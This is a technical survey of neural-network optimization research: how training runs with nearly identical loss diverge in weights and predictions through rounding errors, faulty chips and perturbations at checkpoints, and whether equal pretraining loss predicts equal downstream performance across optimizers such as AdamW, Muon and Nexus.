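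For two-layer ReLU networks that fit their data exactly, Zhang, Kim and colleagues proved that the solutions within one optimizer's limit form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, 4P hidden units are enough, where P is the number of on/off patterns a unit can have across the training inputs. P can grow like nʳ for n inputs that span r dimensions, so this width soon becomes impractical. In a small example, they also proved that AdamW and Muon can reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects.

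How the loss changes along a path between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how good a model is. Vlaar and Frankle measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its final weights. Starting from weights already trained on a large photograph collection removed the barrier, a rise in loss along this line, and improved accuracy on test images. Training on less data could also remove the barrier, but it reduced accuracy.

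### A theorem about three optimizers

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, Adam and Muon can keep the loss differences between inputs identical while the cosine similarity of their weights tends to zero. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The theorem concerns a model ABx, with two weight matrices and no nonlinear units, that learns a linear target y = Hx. It assumes that:

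- the columns of H are perpendicular and equally long, and all its nonzero entries have the same size
- the inputs vary equally in every direction
- the hidden layer and the output each have at least three times as many dimensions as the input
- A starts at zero, and B starts as a multiple of the identity matrix with rows of zeros below it
- every step uses the exact gradient on all the data, and Adam and Muon keep no running averages.

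Under these conditions, AB always equals cH, where the number c depends on the optimizer and the step. The squared-error loss on an input of length ρ is then μ²ρ²(1 − c)²/2, where μ is the length of H's columns. The difference in loss between any two inputs of the same length is therefore zero under every optimizer. The pattern in language models holds exactly here, but rather trivially, because inputs of the same length are all equally hard.

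For example, let the input be a single number x and the target be (x, 0, 0). B is then a column (b, 0, 0), so only A's first column affects the output. In the proof, Adam keeps adding to A's second column and Muon to its third, while gradient descent leaves both at zero. Suppose b and the first entry of A have settled near 1, and Adam's second column and Muon's third have each grown by 0.01 per step for 10,000 steps. All three networks still compute the same function, but the cosine similarity of their weights is about 0.014 between gradient descent and either of the others, and 0.0002 between Adam and Muon.

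The gradient for the unused columns is exactly zero. Adam's step in this model depends only on the gradient's sign, and the proof relies on a special rule that lets the optimizer take a nonzero step when the gradient is zero. Ordinary software would leave those weights unchanged, so the cosine similarity would not tend to zero. The theorem shows how far weights can diverge when they don't affect the function, but it doesn't explain why they diverge in practice.

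Zhang and colleagues also checked whether language models resemble this setting. They found average angles close to 90 degrees between the hidden states of different tokens and between the columns of estimated maps from one layer to the next. This is weak evidence of a resemblance, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, and they did not check for the equal sizes that the theorem requires.

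Their more informative measurements compared, on real models, the Adam model with models from other optimizers when both had the same validation loss. The cosine similarity between the Adam and Muon models was 0.641 at a loss of 4.261 nats and 0.377 at 3.588 nats, even though the runs had started from identical weights. These values are hard to interpret on their own, since Singh and colleagues found a similarity of 0.374 between two untrained image classifiers with independent random weights. Those classifiers were similar because the scale factors in both networks started at 1.

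### What "overparameterised" means for a language model

"Overparameterized" usually describes a network with more weights than training examples, which can fit every example exactly. If p weights must satisfy n conditions, the exact solutions typically form a set with p − n dimensions. With ten weights and three conditions, for example, that set would have seven dimensions.

Language models trained in a single pass don't fit this description. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on about 5.2 billion tokens each over 10,000 steps, or 42 tokens per weight, and the loss stayed above 3.4 nats. The formula of Wen and colleagues gives a loss of 1.73 nats even with unlimited weights and text.

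Such a model can still have more weights than it needs for a given loss. Fixing the average loss puts only one condition on the weights, so above the minimum, many settings have the same loss even when there are no flat directions. For example, if the loss is (w₁² + w₂²)/2, every point on a circle centered on the minimum has the same loss, though the models at opposite points can make quite different errors.

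Near the minimum, weights can move much further in flat directions than in curved ones for the same increase in loss. For an increase of 0.01 nats, a weight can move by 0.14 where the curvature is 1, and by 141 where it is one millionth. For language models, overparameterisation is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, which depends on how many directions allow a large movement for a small increase in loss.

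More training data can make different sets of weights differ in loss, but often only slightly. If one training image in a million showed a red circle, relying on colour instead of shape would raise the average loss by only about 0.000003 nats.

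## How small perturbations grow while the loss stays the same

Suppose two training runs share the same starting weights, data stream and optimizer, and differ only by one rounding error. By the end, their models can differ as much as if they had started from unrelated random weights, even though their loss curves are indistinguishable.

Small numerical differences are hard to avoid. Computers round after every addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which the processor adds them, and fast software often doesn't fix that order. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network operations, and measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in one operation's output. Forcing cuDNN to give repeatable results made it about 15 per cent slower.

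### When a difference grows

Let δ be the difference between the two runs' weights along a direction in which the loss has curvature h. Both runs see the same batches, so in the one-weight model their update noise is identical and drops out of the difference. Each SGD step then gives

δ ← (1 − ηh)δ

With a learning rate of 0.01, the sign of the curvature decides what happens over 1,000 steps:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Factor after 1,000 steps |
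|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.01 | 21,000 |

A small difference between the weights of two training runs shrinks in directions where the loss curves gently upwards and persists in directions where it is flat. The difference grows where the loss curves downwards. If it grows by 1% per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 0.1 in about 2,100 steps. Differences also grow where the loss curves upwards so sharply that the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

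The loss of a linear classifier is convex, so a rounding error should not grow during training. Summers and Dinneen confirmed this by changing one starting weight by one bit. After training, their linear models gave the same answer on every test image, and their losses varied by about 10⁻⁷ nats. Adding one hidden layer raised the standard deviation of the loss to between 0.002 and 0.005 nats.

This kind of growth can change a model's answers without changing its loss. Suppose each feature in the earlier classifier of squares and circles passes through three layers that share one weight, so the score is a³s + b³c. The training loss then depends only on a³ + b³. If both weights start at 0.01, they grow equally. When the loss reaches 0.049 nats, a³ and b³ are both 1.5, and the model gives a red circle a 0.50 probability of being a square.

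If b instead starts 1 per cent lower, at 0.0099, a grows faster because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the square of that weight. With a very small learning rate, 1/b − 1/a stays at about 1.01 throughout training. When the loss again reaches 0.049 nats, a³ is 2.80, b³ is 0.20, and the probability for the red circle has fallen to 0.07. In this model, a rounding error would grow only about a hundredfold relative to the weights, too little to matter, but a deep network may pass through many such stages.

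### One changed bit or a new seed

Summers and Dinneen originally wanted to know which source of randomness makes training runs differ most. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, while holding the other sources fixed. They then tried the smallest change they could make, moving one randomly chosen first-layer weight to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

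| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test loss (nats) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.0074 | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Order of the data | 0.0082 | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| cuDNN's arithmetic | 0.0083 | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| One bit of one weight | 0.0068 | 0.21 | 10.6 |

In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end, the two runs had almost the same accuracy, 90.0 and 90.12 per cent.

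A small language model behaved the same way, with a disagreement rate of 17.7 per cent after a one-bit change and 17.3 per cent with new starting weights. On handwritten digit recognition, a much easier task, a one-bit change caused about half as much disagreement as new starting weights did.

A change can therefore send a run along a different path without altering the distribution of outcomes, meaning which models the training procedure can produce and how often it produces each. Changing a single bit is like shuffling a deck of cards once more, which changes the hand but not the odds of a good one. A badly chosen learning rate changes both the path and the distribution.

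One pair of runs can show that the path changed, but it gives little evidence about whether the distribution of losses changed. Given the standard deviations in the table, the losses of two runs typically differ by about 0.01 nats by chance, which would hide a real shift of 0.002 nats. Averaging 100 runs in each group would reduce the chance difference to about 0.001 nats.

### Faulty chips

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes wrong results without signalling an error. It caused six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training, according to Meta, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while Gemini was training. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied its effects using 15 nodes (servers that each hold several AI chips) that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. Some had passed the tests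 at first and begun to fail only after being used for training.

The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and ran the same training on both at once. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so all the healthy nodes produced exactly the same numbers. Any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

#### Small errors, similar drift

To measure the error in a single step, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy node's weights onto the faulty node after every update, which stopped errors from building up. They then compared the faulty gradient g′ with the correct gradient g:

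relative error = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

The largest error at any step was 5.1 per cent, on node 11. On most nodes the largest error was below 2 per cent, and on node 3 it was about 10⁻¹⁵. The errors also came in bursts. In a separate test of the attention layers, node 7 computed correctly for most of the run, with occasional spikes of wrong values.

Next, they stopped copying the weights and let each pair train freely. The model had the size and design of Llama 3 8B and trained on Wikipedia for 2,500 steps, with about a million tokens per batch. The loss curves from all the faulty nodes looked identical to the healthy node's, but the weights drifted steadily away. Node 13's weights matched the healthy node's exactly until about step 450, then drifted quickly too.

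The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, although some nodes made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss surface probably sets the rate, and that the fault only triggers the separation. The one-bit experiments support this, because if the smallest possible change is enough to separate two runs, a larger change adds little to the separation.

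The matching loss curves don't rule out a constant bias in the errors, because 2,500 steps may be too few for its effect on the loss to show.

#### Fine-tuning on faulty nodes

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy node with the data in a different random order. The table gives percentages for the faulty nodes whose answers differed from the healthy node's, excluding two failed runs on node 6.

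| Task | Accuracy, healthy node | Accuracy, affected nodes | Disagreement, affected nodes | Disagreement, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8 | 89.7–90.8 | 3–6 | 7 |
| MathQA | 37.2 | 34.5–38.6 | 32–42 | 57 |
| ScienceQA | 84.2 | 84.3–88.3 | 3–21 | 15 |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8 | 83.4–87.1 | 14–17 | 19 |
| BoolQ | 90.1 | 89.9–90.8 | 3–4 | 5 |
| RACE | 87.5 | 87.1–88.1 | 6–7 | 10 |

The effect was largest on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. The models trained on four of the nodes gave exactly the same answers as the model trained on the healthy node. The models from ten other nodes gave different answers on 35 to 42 per cent of the questions, and the model from one more node did so on 32 per cent. Changing the seed changed 57 per cent of the answers. Disagreement was probably so high because the questions were hard for the models, and a small change can overturn a weak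 preference among the answers.

The size of a node's gradient errors in pretraining did not predict how much its answers would change. Node 3's largest error was 10⁻¹⁵, and its answers differed on 42 per cent of the MathQA questions, compared with 39 per cent for node 11, which had the largest error of any node. The comparison is rough because a faulty chip's error rate depends on its workload, so node 3 may have made larger errors during fine-tuning.

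Ma and colleagues say that the faults caused no more disagreement than a new seed did. Excluding the failed runs, this is true for five tasks. On ScienceQA, disagreement exceeded the new seed's 14.6 per cent on six nodes, and reached 21.5 per cent on node 9. This could easily be chance, since there was only one other seed to compare against.

Most of these results look like new draws from the same distribution. On MathQA, the 11 affected nodes averaged 37.0 per cent accuracy, and the two healthy runs scored 37.2 and 38.8. Node 6 is the exception. Its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model scored zero. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. Node 6's model for RACE also scored zero.

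The loss also spiked on nodes 4 and 7 during the CosmosQA runs, but it settled, and both models ended at 90.3 per cent. So the timing of a spike can matter as much as its size. Node 6's gradient error had never exceeded 0.4 per cent in pretraining, so a small error in one run guarantees little about the next. This failure was visible in the loss curve.

#### How far the results carry

Each run used a single node, so every calculation ran on faulty hardware. In a cluster of thousands of nodes, averaging one faulty node's gradients with those from healthy nodes would dilute its errors. That should reduce the risk of a spike but might not prevent the drift, since even a tiny error can start it.

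The pretraining runs also covered only 2,500 steps of a learning-rate schedule designed for 100,000, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 2,000. No loss spikes occurred in pretraining, but Ma and colleagues say that longer runs or larger models might produce them.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

The effect of a perturbation also depends on when it happens. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random cropping and flipping of the images. They then measured the error rate at 30 points along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They called the network stable from step k if the error rate never rose more than 2 percentage points above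 the two models' average error rate.

Of the networks they tested, only a small one for handwritten digits was close to stable from the start. For the others, the worst blend did no better than random guessing. All of them became stable later:

| Network | Data | Stable from |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 per cent of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3 per cent |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16 per cent |
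| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 per cent |

Copies that branch later have less time to separate, which alone could have produced this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copies for a full-length run after the branch and got the same results.

In that test the copies see different batches after the branch, so new differences enter at every step. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) isolated the growth of one difference by perturbing one copy once and then training both on exactly the same batches. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a loss barrier between the final models. The same small perturbations did far less when applied just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only a perturbation a tenth the size of the random starting weights still left a barrier.

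Larger batches, a longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Combining the wider network with a longer warm-up reduced the sensitivity further but did not remove the barriers caused by perturbing the starting weights.

Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially over training, and that it followed almost the same curve whatever the size of the perturbation. A burst of exponential growth that ended very early would fit both observations, but they do not identify the mechanism.

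Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering one model's units to match the other's, but this did not lower the barriers. They take this as a sign that the models differ in function. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Theus and colleagues got much lower barriers from learned alignments than from the kind of weight matching Kwok and colleagues used. Their view also rests on the finding that the models' internal representations of the same images differed more when the barriers were higher.

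*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that disturbed the directions that would later become the top singular vectors of the weight matrices (the directions a matrix stretches most), long before they had settled. As the disturbance increased, a barrier appeared between the final models, and their top singular vectors no longer matched. Branches may therefore stay connected once these main directions settle early in training.

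Summers and Dinneen trained classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let the randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness varied from the start. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, since similar networks pass Frankle's test after 3 per cent of training. Both results can be right, because two models with no barrier between them can still give different answers. The early steps may determine the region in which a run ends up, while later noise may still affect which borderline images the model gets right.

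### Sensitivity in language models

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, ran a similar test on a language model of 77 million weights. At each of ten checkpoints they made a tiny change to one copy, and then trained both copies on the same batches. The effect depended heavily on the checkpoint. These are the results for two of them, 1,000 steps after the change:

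| | Changed at step 2,000 | Changed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token differs | About 27 per cent | 1–1.5 per cent |
| Generated texts that stay identical | 0 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Benchmark answers that stay the same | 87 per cent | 99 per cent |

In a shorter test from step 2,000, a relative change of about 10⁻⁵ in the weights altered 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physics. Accuracy stayed at 56.0 per cent.

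The weights are not the only place where a difference can grow. Adam's step is roughly proportional to m/√v, where m and v are its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Small differences Δm and Δv therefore change the step by about

Δm/√v − mΔv/(2v^(3/2))

A difference in the weights changes the gradient, which changes the optimizer's two running averages, m and v. These change the next step, and so the weights again. Where gradients are usually small, √v is small too, and dividing by it magnifies the difference. When Liu and colleagues perturbed m or v instead of the weights, the runs separated by about as much. Two checkpoints with identical weights can therefore lead to different models if their m or v differs.

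Much of this has little effect on the loss because many of the changed predictions were between tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29. Swapping these probabilities changes the model's top choice, but it changes the loss by at most 0.034 nats, and the sign depends on which token is correct. Generated text is more sensitive to such changes because each token depends on the ones before it. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing, only about 37 per cent of 100-token texts would stay the same.

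Still, the loss did not always stay exactly the same. The copies' held-out losses differed by up to 0.06 nats, nearly as much as the losses of Zhang and colleagues' Adam and Muon models differed from each other. Changing the batch order instead led to a difference of about 0.5 nats, far more than reshuffling normally causes. The small model may have been unusually sensitive, or something else may have differed in that comparison.

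The most sensitive checkpoint also varied by seed, falling at step 1,500, 2,000 or 3,500 of a 5,000-step run. The least sensitive one was always at step 4,000 or later. Image classifiers are most sensitive in the first fraction of a per cent of training, but this language model's sensitivity could also be high well into the run.

Effects were much smaller in OLMo-1B, a pretrained model with about 1.5 billion weights. After 1,000 further steps, the top token differed in 2.3 per cent of cases and the loss changed by about 0.0002 nats, though more than a third of generated texts changed. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks were far more stable, but extra pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned BERT checkpoints on two language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive.

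Liu and colleagues suppressed most of the divergence in their small model by damping Adam's updates during the sensitive periods. The share of differing top tokens fell to 0.83 per cent, and 88 per cent of generated texts stayed identical. But the validation loss rose by 0.11 nats. Reversing that increase would take roughly 60 per cent more computation, according to the scaling-law estimate used for optimizers.

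## Whether equal pretraining loss means equal performance on other tasks

Most people who train a language model care more about how well it answers questions, solves problems or writes code than how well it predicts web pages. Researchers call performance on such tasks downstream performance, and they often use pretraining loss as an easy way to predict it. Pretraining loss predicts average performance over many tasks well when the training procedure changes in ordinary ways. It is less reliable for single tasks, and researchers can deliberately design procedures for which the prediction fails.

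### Loss-to-loss laws

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's loss on one data set predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law:

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on data sets x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. A small difference in L_x comes with a difference in L_y of about

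ΔL_y ≈ κK(L_x − E_x)^(κ−1) ΔL_x

If two training procedures have the same constants, models with equal L_x also have equal L_y. A change to the procedure can therefore make L_y differ at equal L_x only if it alters the constants.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this with more than 6,000 checkpoints in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). They trained Llama transformers and Mamba models on one of three text collections, changed one factor at a time, and added published models for comparison. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a fixed-size internal state. They measured downstream performance by the loss on the correct answer to a test question, given the question.

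Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing Llama with Mamba shifted it only slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had no visible effect. The table gives losses in nats for models with about 420 million weights after training on 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages. The last column is the average over five tests, three of which are shown in the table.

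| Training data | Model | FineWeb-Edu text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | Mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
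| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

Within each pair, the two designs have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text and similar averages across the tests, but they differ more on individual tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 nats.

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 also have nearly equal losses on FineWeb-Edu text, and their average losses across the tests differ by at most 0.1 nats. But they differ much more on individual tests. The C4 models do better on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely ending of an everyday description, and much worse on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

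#### The tokenizer

Versions of *LLMs on the Line* differ on whether the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, matters much. In one, Mayilvahanan and colleagues name it alongside the pretraining data as a factor that determines the curve. The conference abstract lists it among the factors with limited impact.

Much of the difference comes from the unit. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, so losses from different tokenizers are not comparable. Bits per byte removes this problem:

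bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss in nats) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one tokenizer splits a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model with a loss of 3 nats per token using the first tokenizer and a model with a loss of 3.75 nats per token using the second both have a total loss of 750 nats on the text, or 1.08 bits per byte. Measured in bits per byte, the tokenizer's effect was minor.

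#### What the laws leave open

The finding about optimizers is based only on AdamW. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied its learning rate, weight decay and schedule. They also tried plain Adam but left those runs out because most failed to converge, and they did not test Muon. They cite other work in which a less conventional training procedure markedly changed how loss translated into downstream accuracy. That procedure gradually adds layers during training and copies their starting weights from a smaller model.

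The loss on the correct answer also doesn't measure how much probability the model gives the wrong answers. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it scores the correct option above the others, so accuracy can stay flat while this loss falls. Mamba never beat random guessing on two of the tests, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, although its loss on them followed the power law.

### Same predictions, different internal features

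Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, made the first systematic case that models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently on other tasks. They studied masked language models, which fill in missing words, and found that downstream performance could be improved with almost no change in pretraining loss by training for longer after the loss had levelled off, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm.

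For most of these experiments they generated artificial text, some from a random grammar and some from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. This let them calculate the true probability of every missing word, and so the lowest possible loss. Models near that minimum must make nearly the same predictions on the training distribution, so any large difference between the models must be in their internal signals or in what they do on unfamiliar inputs.

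Liu and colleagues tested the models' internal signals with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those signals while the models' weights stay fixed. On the grammar data, they trained the probe to identify symbols in the tree that had generated each sentence.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A, accuracy (per cent) | Task B, accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
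| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The adversarial run had a second objective designed to damage downstream performance while keeping the pretraining loss low. The look-up table was hypothetical. Liu and colleagues gave the probe the true probabilities directly, as if a model had memorised them and computed nothing else useful. These two rows show that a low loss doesn't guarantee useful internal features, but changing the batch size is unlikely to produce either kind of model.

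In an experiment closer to normal practice, Liu and colleagues trained a model of 330 million weights on real books, with and without two common safeguards against overfitting. These were weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both versions reached a validation loss of 1.85 nats. After fine-tuning, the version without the safeguards was between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points less accurate on three language tasks. Liu and colleagues give no error margins for the accuracies, so the random seed could explain part of these differences.

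On the grammar data, probe accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent as model size grew from 9 to 950 million weights, with almost no change in loss. This may simply be because larger models usually represent each token with more numbers. A linear probe then has more inputs, which can raise its accuracy even if the larger model has learned nothing new.

#### Flatness as an explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. Among models with nearly equal loss, flatter models, meaning those with a smaller trace, generally did better on downstream tasks. On another grammar task, the ordinary model, with a trace of 8.0, was 55.7 per cent accurate, while the adversarial model, with a trace of 19.3, was 50.2 per cent accurate.

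They also prove that SGD drifts towards flatter solutions once it reaches the lowest possible loss. The network abx shows how. Let g be the gradient of one batch's loss with respect to the product ab. An SGD step changes the weights to

a − ηgb and b − ηga

Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

The cross terms cancel, so the difference between a² and b² shrinks at every step in which g is not zero, whether g is positive or negative. With η = 0.01 and g typically around 1 in size, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps. If the loss keeps ab close to 1, a network that starts at a = 10 and b = 0.1 moves towards a = b = 1, and its largest curvature falls from about 100 to 2. In a language model, this drift continues because the loss never reaches zero, so individual batches keep producing nonzero gradients.

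In this example, the flatter network computes the same function as the sharper one, so it is no more useful. For flatness to matter on other tasks, flatter solutions in larger networks would also need to have better features. Liu and colleagues prove that they do in a small case. They take strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, hide one bracket, and train a one-layer transformer to restore it. The network can reach zero loss either by counting the brackets or by combining many random features, and the flattest solution is the one that counts brackets. A network with this solution can then learn from n examples to measure the imbalance in random strings of brackets, and it makes no errors with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

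For real text, the best evidence comes from an experiment that changed flatness directly. Liu and colleagues retrained the book model without dropout or weight decay but with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favours flat regions. The trace fell from 34.9 to 22.2, and accuracy on one task recovered from 60.2 to 62.5 per cent, although the pretraining loss was slightly worse at 1.89 nats. This supports the idea that flatness improves accuracy, but the method also changes other aspects of training besides the trace.

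### Nexus

Probing and fine-tuning both involve more training after pretraining. Two models with equal loss that perform differently without any further training would be a stronger challenge to the loss-to-loss laws. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in ordinary next-token models.

#### What changes in the update

Training software often splits a batch into mini-batches, computes each mini-batch's gradient at the same weights, and adds the gradients together before the optimizer takes a step. For each batch, Nexus instead makes a temporary copy of the weights and updates the copy slightly after each mini-batch. AdamW then updates the real weights, using the copy's total displacement in place of the gradient.

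Each gradient after the first therefore comes from slightly shifted weights. Take two mini-batches with losses L₁ and L₂, gradients g₁ and g₂, and Hessians H₁ and H₂, and let γ be the size of the copy's steps. Ignoring a rescaling of the gradients, the total is about

g₁ + g₂ − γH₂g₁

Either mini-batch could have come first. Averaging over the two orders gives

g₁ + g₂ − (γ/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

which is the gradient of

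L₁ + L₂ − (γ/2) g₁·g₂

The update therefore lowers both losses and makes the two gradients point in more similar directions. When the directions are similar, a step that improves the model on one mini-batch tends to improve it on the other. Nexus also rescales each gradient to a fixed length, so the optimizer can't increase g₁·g₂ just by making the gradients larger. The extra computation added 0.6 to 2.5 per cent to training time.

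Chen and Zhang's group expects this to help on new tasks, because agreement among the sources of training text should extend to text the model hasn't seen. They prove this for a simple case in which every source has a bowl-shaped loss with the same curvature a, and the positions of the minima have variance σ². With K sources, the expected loss on a new task from the same distribution exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K. A model whose sources nearly share a minimum can therefore have the same training loss as one whose sources don't, if its minimum loss on each source is higher. The model with the closer minima will then do better on the new task, on average.

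Under the theorem, the benefit can only be small when there are many sources. The scatter contributes aσ²(1 − 1/K)/2 to the training loss, and the penalty on a new task is 2/(K − 1) times that contribution, or about 4 per cent for 50 sources. If the scatter contributed 0.5 nats, removing it at equal training loss would lower the loss on a new task by about 0.02 nats. Exam questions are also not a random draw from the same distribution as web text and code.

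#### Results at equal loss

Chen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 2.3 billion weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. For the largest model, they tried four values of γ and chose 0.10, the highest value that didn't raise the pretraining loss above AdamW's. They then averaged the loss over eight downstream tests.

The runs behind these averages still differ slightly in pretraining loss. The last column of the table corrects for this with a straight line through two AdamW runs, one with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and one with a cosine schedule. The cosine run ended at 1.526 nats in pretraining and 1.572 downstream, and the line has a slope of 0.76. A third AdamW run, twice as long, lies within 0.002 nats of this line.

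| Run | Pretraining loss | Mean downstream loss | Distance below AdamW's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 0 |
| AdamW, batches half the size | 1.627 | 1.654 | −0.005 |
| Muon | 1.577 | 1.606 | 0.005 |
| Nexus, γ = 0.01 | 1.598 | 1.623 | 0.004 |
| Nexus, γ = 0.04 | 1.600 | 1.612 | 0.016 |
| Nexus, γ = 0.10 | 1.602 | 1.609 | 0.021 |
| Nexus, γ = 0.40 | 1.622 | 1.629 | 0.016 |

With γ at 0.04 or more, the Nexus results are clearly off the line. The result also held across seeds. Over three runs of a smaller model, both methods had a mean pretraining loss of 1.818 nats, but mean downstream loss was 1.756 with Nexus and 1.786 with AdamW, with standard deviations below 0.002. Over two runs of the largest model, mean accuracy was 40.3 per cent with Nexus and 37.4 per cent with AdamW.

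Chen and colleagues report that the accuracy gain grew with model size, from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, but the gain in downstream loss did not grow, staying between 0.024 and 0.036 nats at all five sizes.

#### Gains on single tests

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 44 to 59 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the largest model's gain in average accuracy. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a whole number, which suggests that Chen and colleagues used only about 100 problems. However, the Nexus model solved more than 95 per cent of the problems that the AdamW model solved, so the gap is probably not due to the choice of problems.

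A different training run could still have given a different gap. In the other comparisons at this size, which varied the schedule, the data or the length of training, the change in GSM8K accuracy ranged from −1 to +8 points. With a cosine schedule, the loss on GSM8K fell by 0.043 nats, more than in the main experiment, but accuracy dropped from 60 to 59 per cent.

Average accuracy can also be lower for the model with the lower loss. At a checkpoint before fine-tuning, Nexus had a lower mean downstream loss than AdamW (1.552 against 1.583 nats) but lower accuracy (39.9 against 41.4 per cent). After both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, Nexus was 2 points more accurate.

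The main experiments used private text, so other groups can't repeat them exactly. On a public data set, the 3-billion-weight Nexus model again had a lower downstream loss than the AdamW model, by 0.026 nats on average. But nearly all of that difference came from one of the eight tests, a programming test called MBPP. An independent replication on public text would be especially useful.

#### Doubts about the mechanism

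It is less clear whether Nexus works for the proposed reason. In the largest models, the similarity between the gradients for pretraining text and GSM8K was slightly lower with Nexus than with AdamW, although GSM8K showed the largest gain. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on individual tasks to find the nearest minimum for each task. Nexus shortened the distances to these minima by less than 3 per cent, except on one task, where the distance grew.

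Nexus also made the loss much flatter. In models with about 1 billion weights, the largest curvature at step 50,000 was 1.6 with Nexus and 8.3 with AdamW. That would fit Liu and colleagues' explanation, but the experiments can't separate the effect of flatness from that of closer minima. Nexus also doesn't help every optimizer. Combined with Muon, it slowed training and gave worse downstream results than with AdamW.

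### Muon and AdamW at equal loss

Chen and colleagues plotted downstream loss against pretraining loss at checkpoints throughout the AdamW and Muon runs, and the two curves almost coincided. Muon did better downstream because it reached a pretraining loss 0.029 nats lower than AdamW's. This is consistent with the table, where Muon's final model lies only 0.005 nats from AdamW's line.

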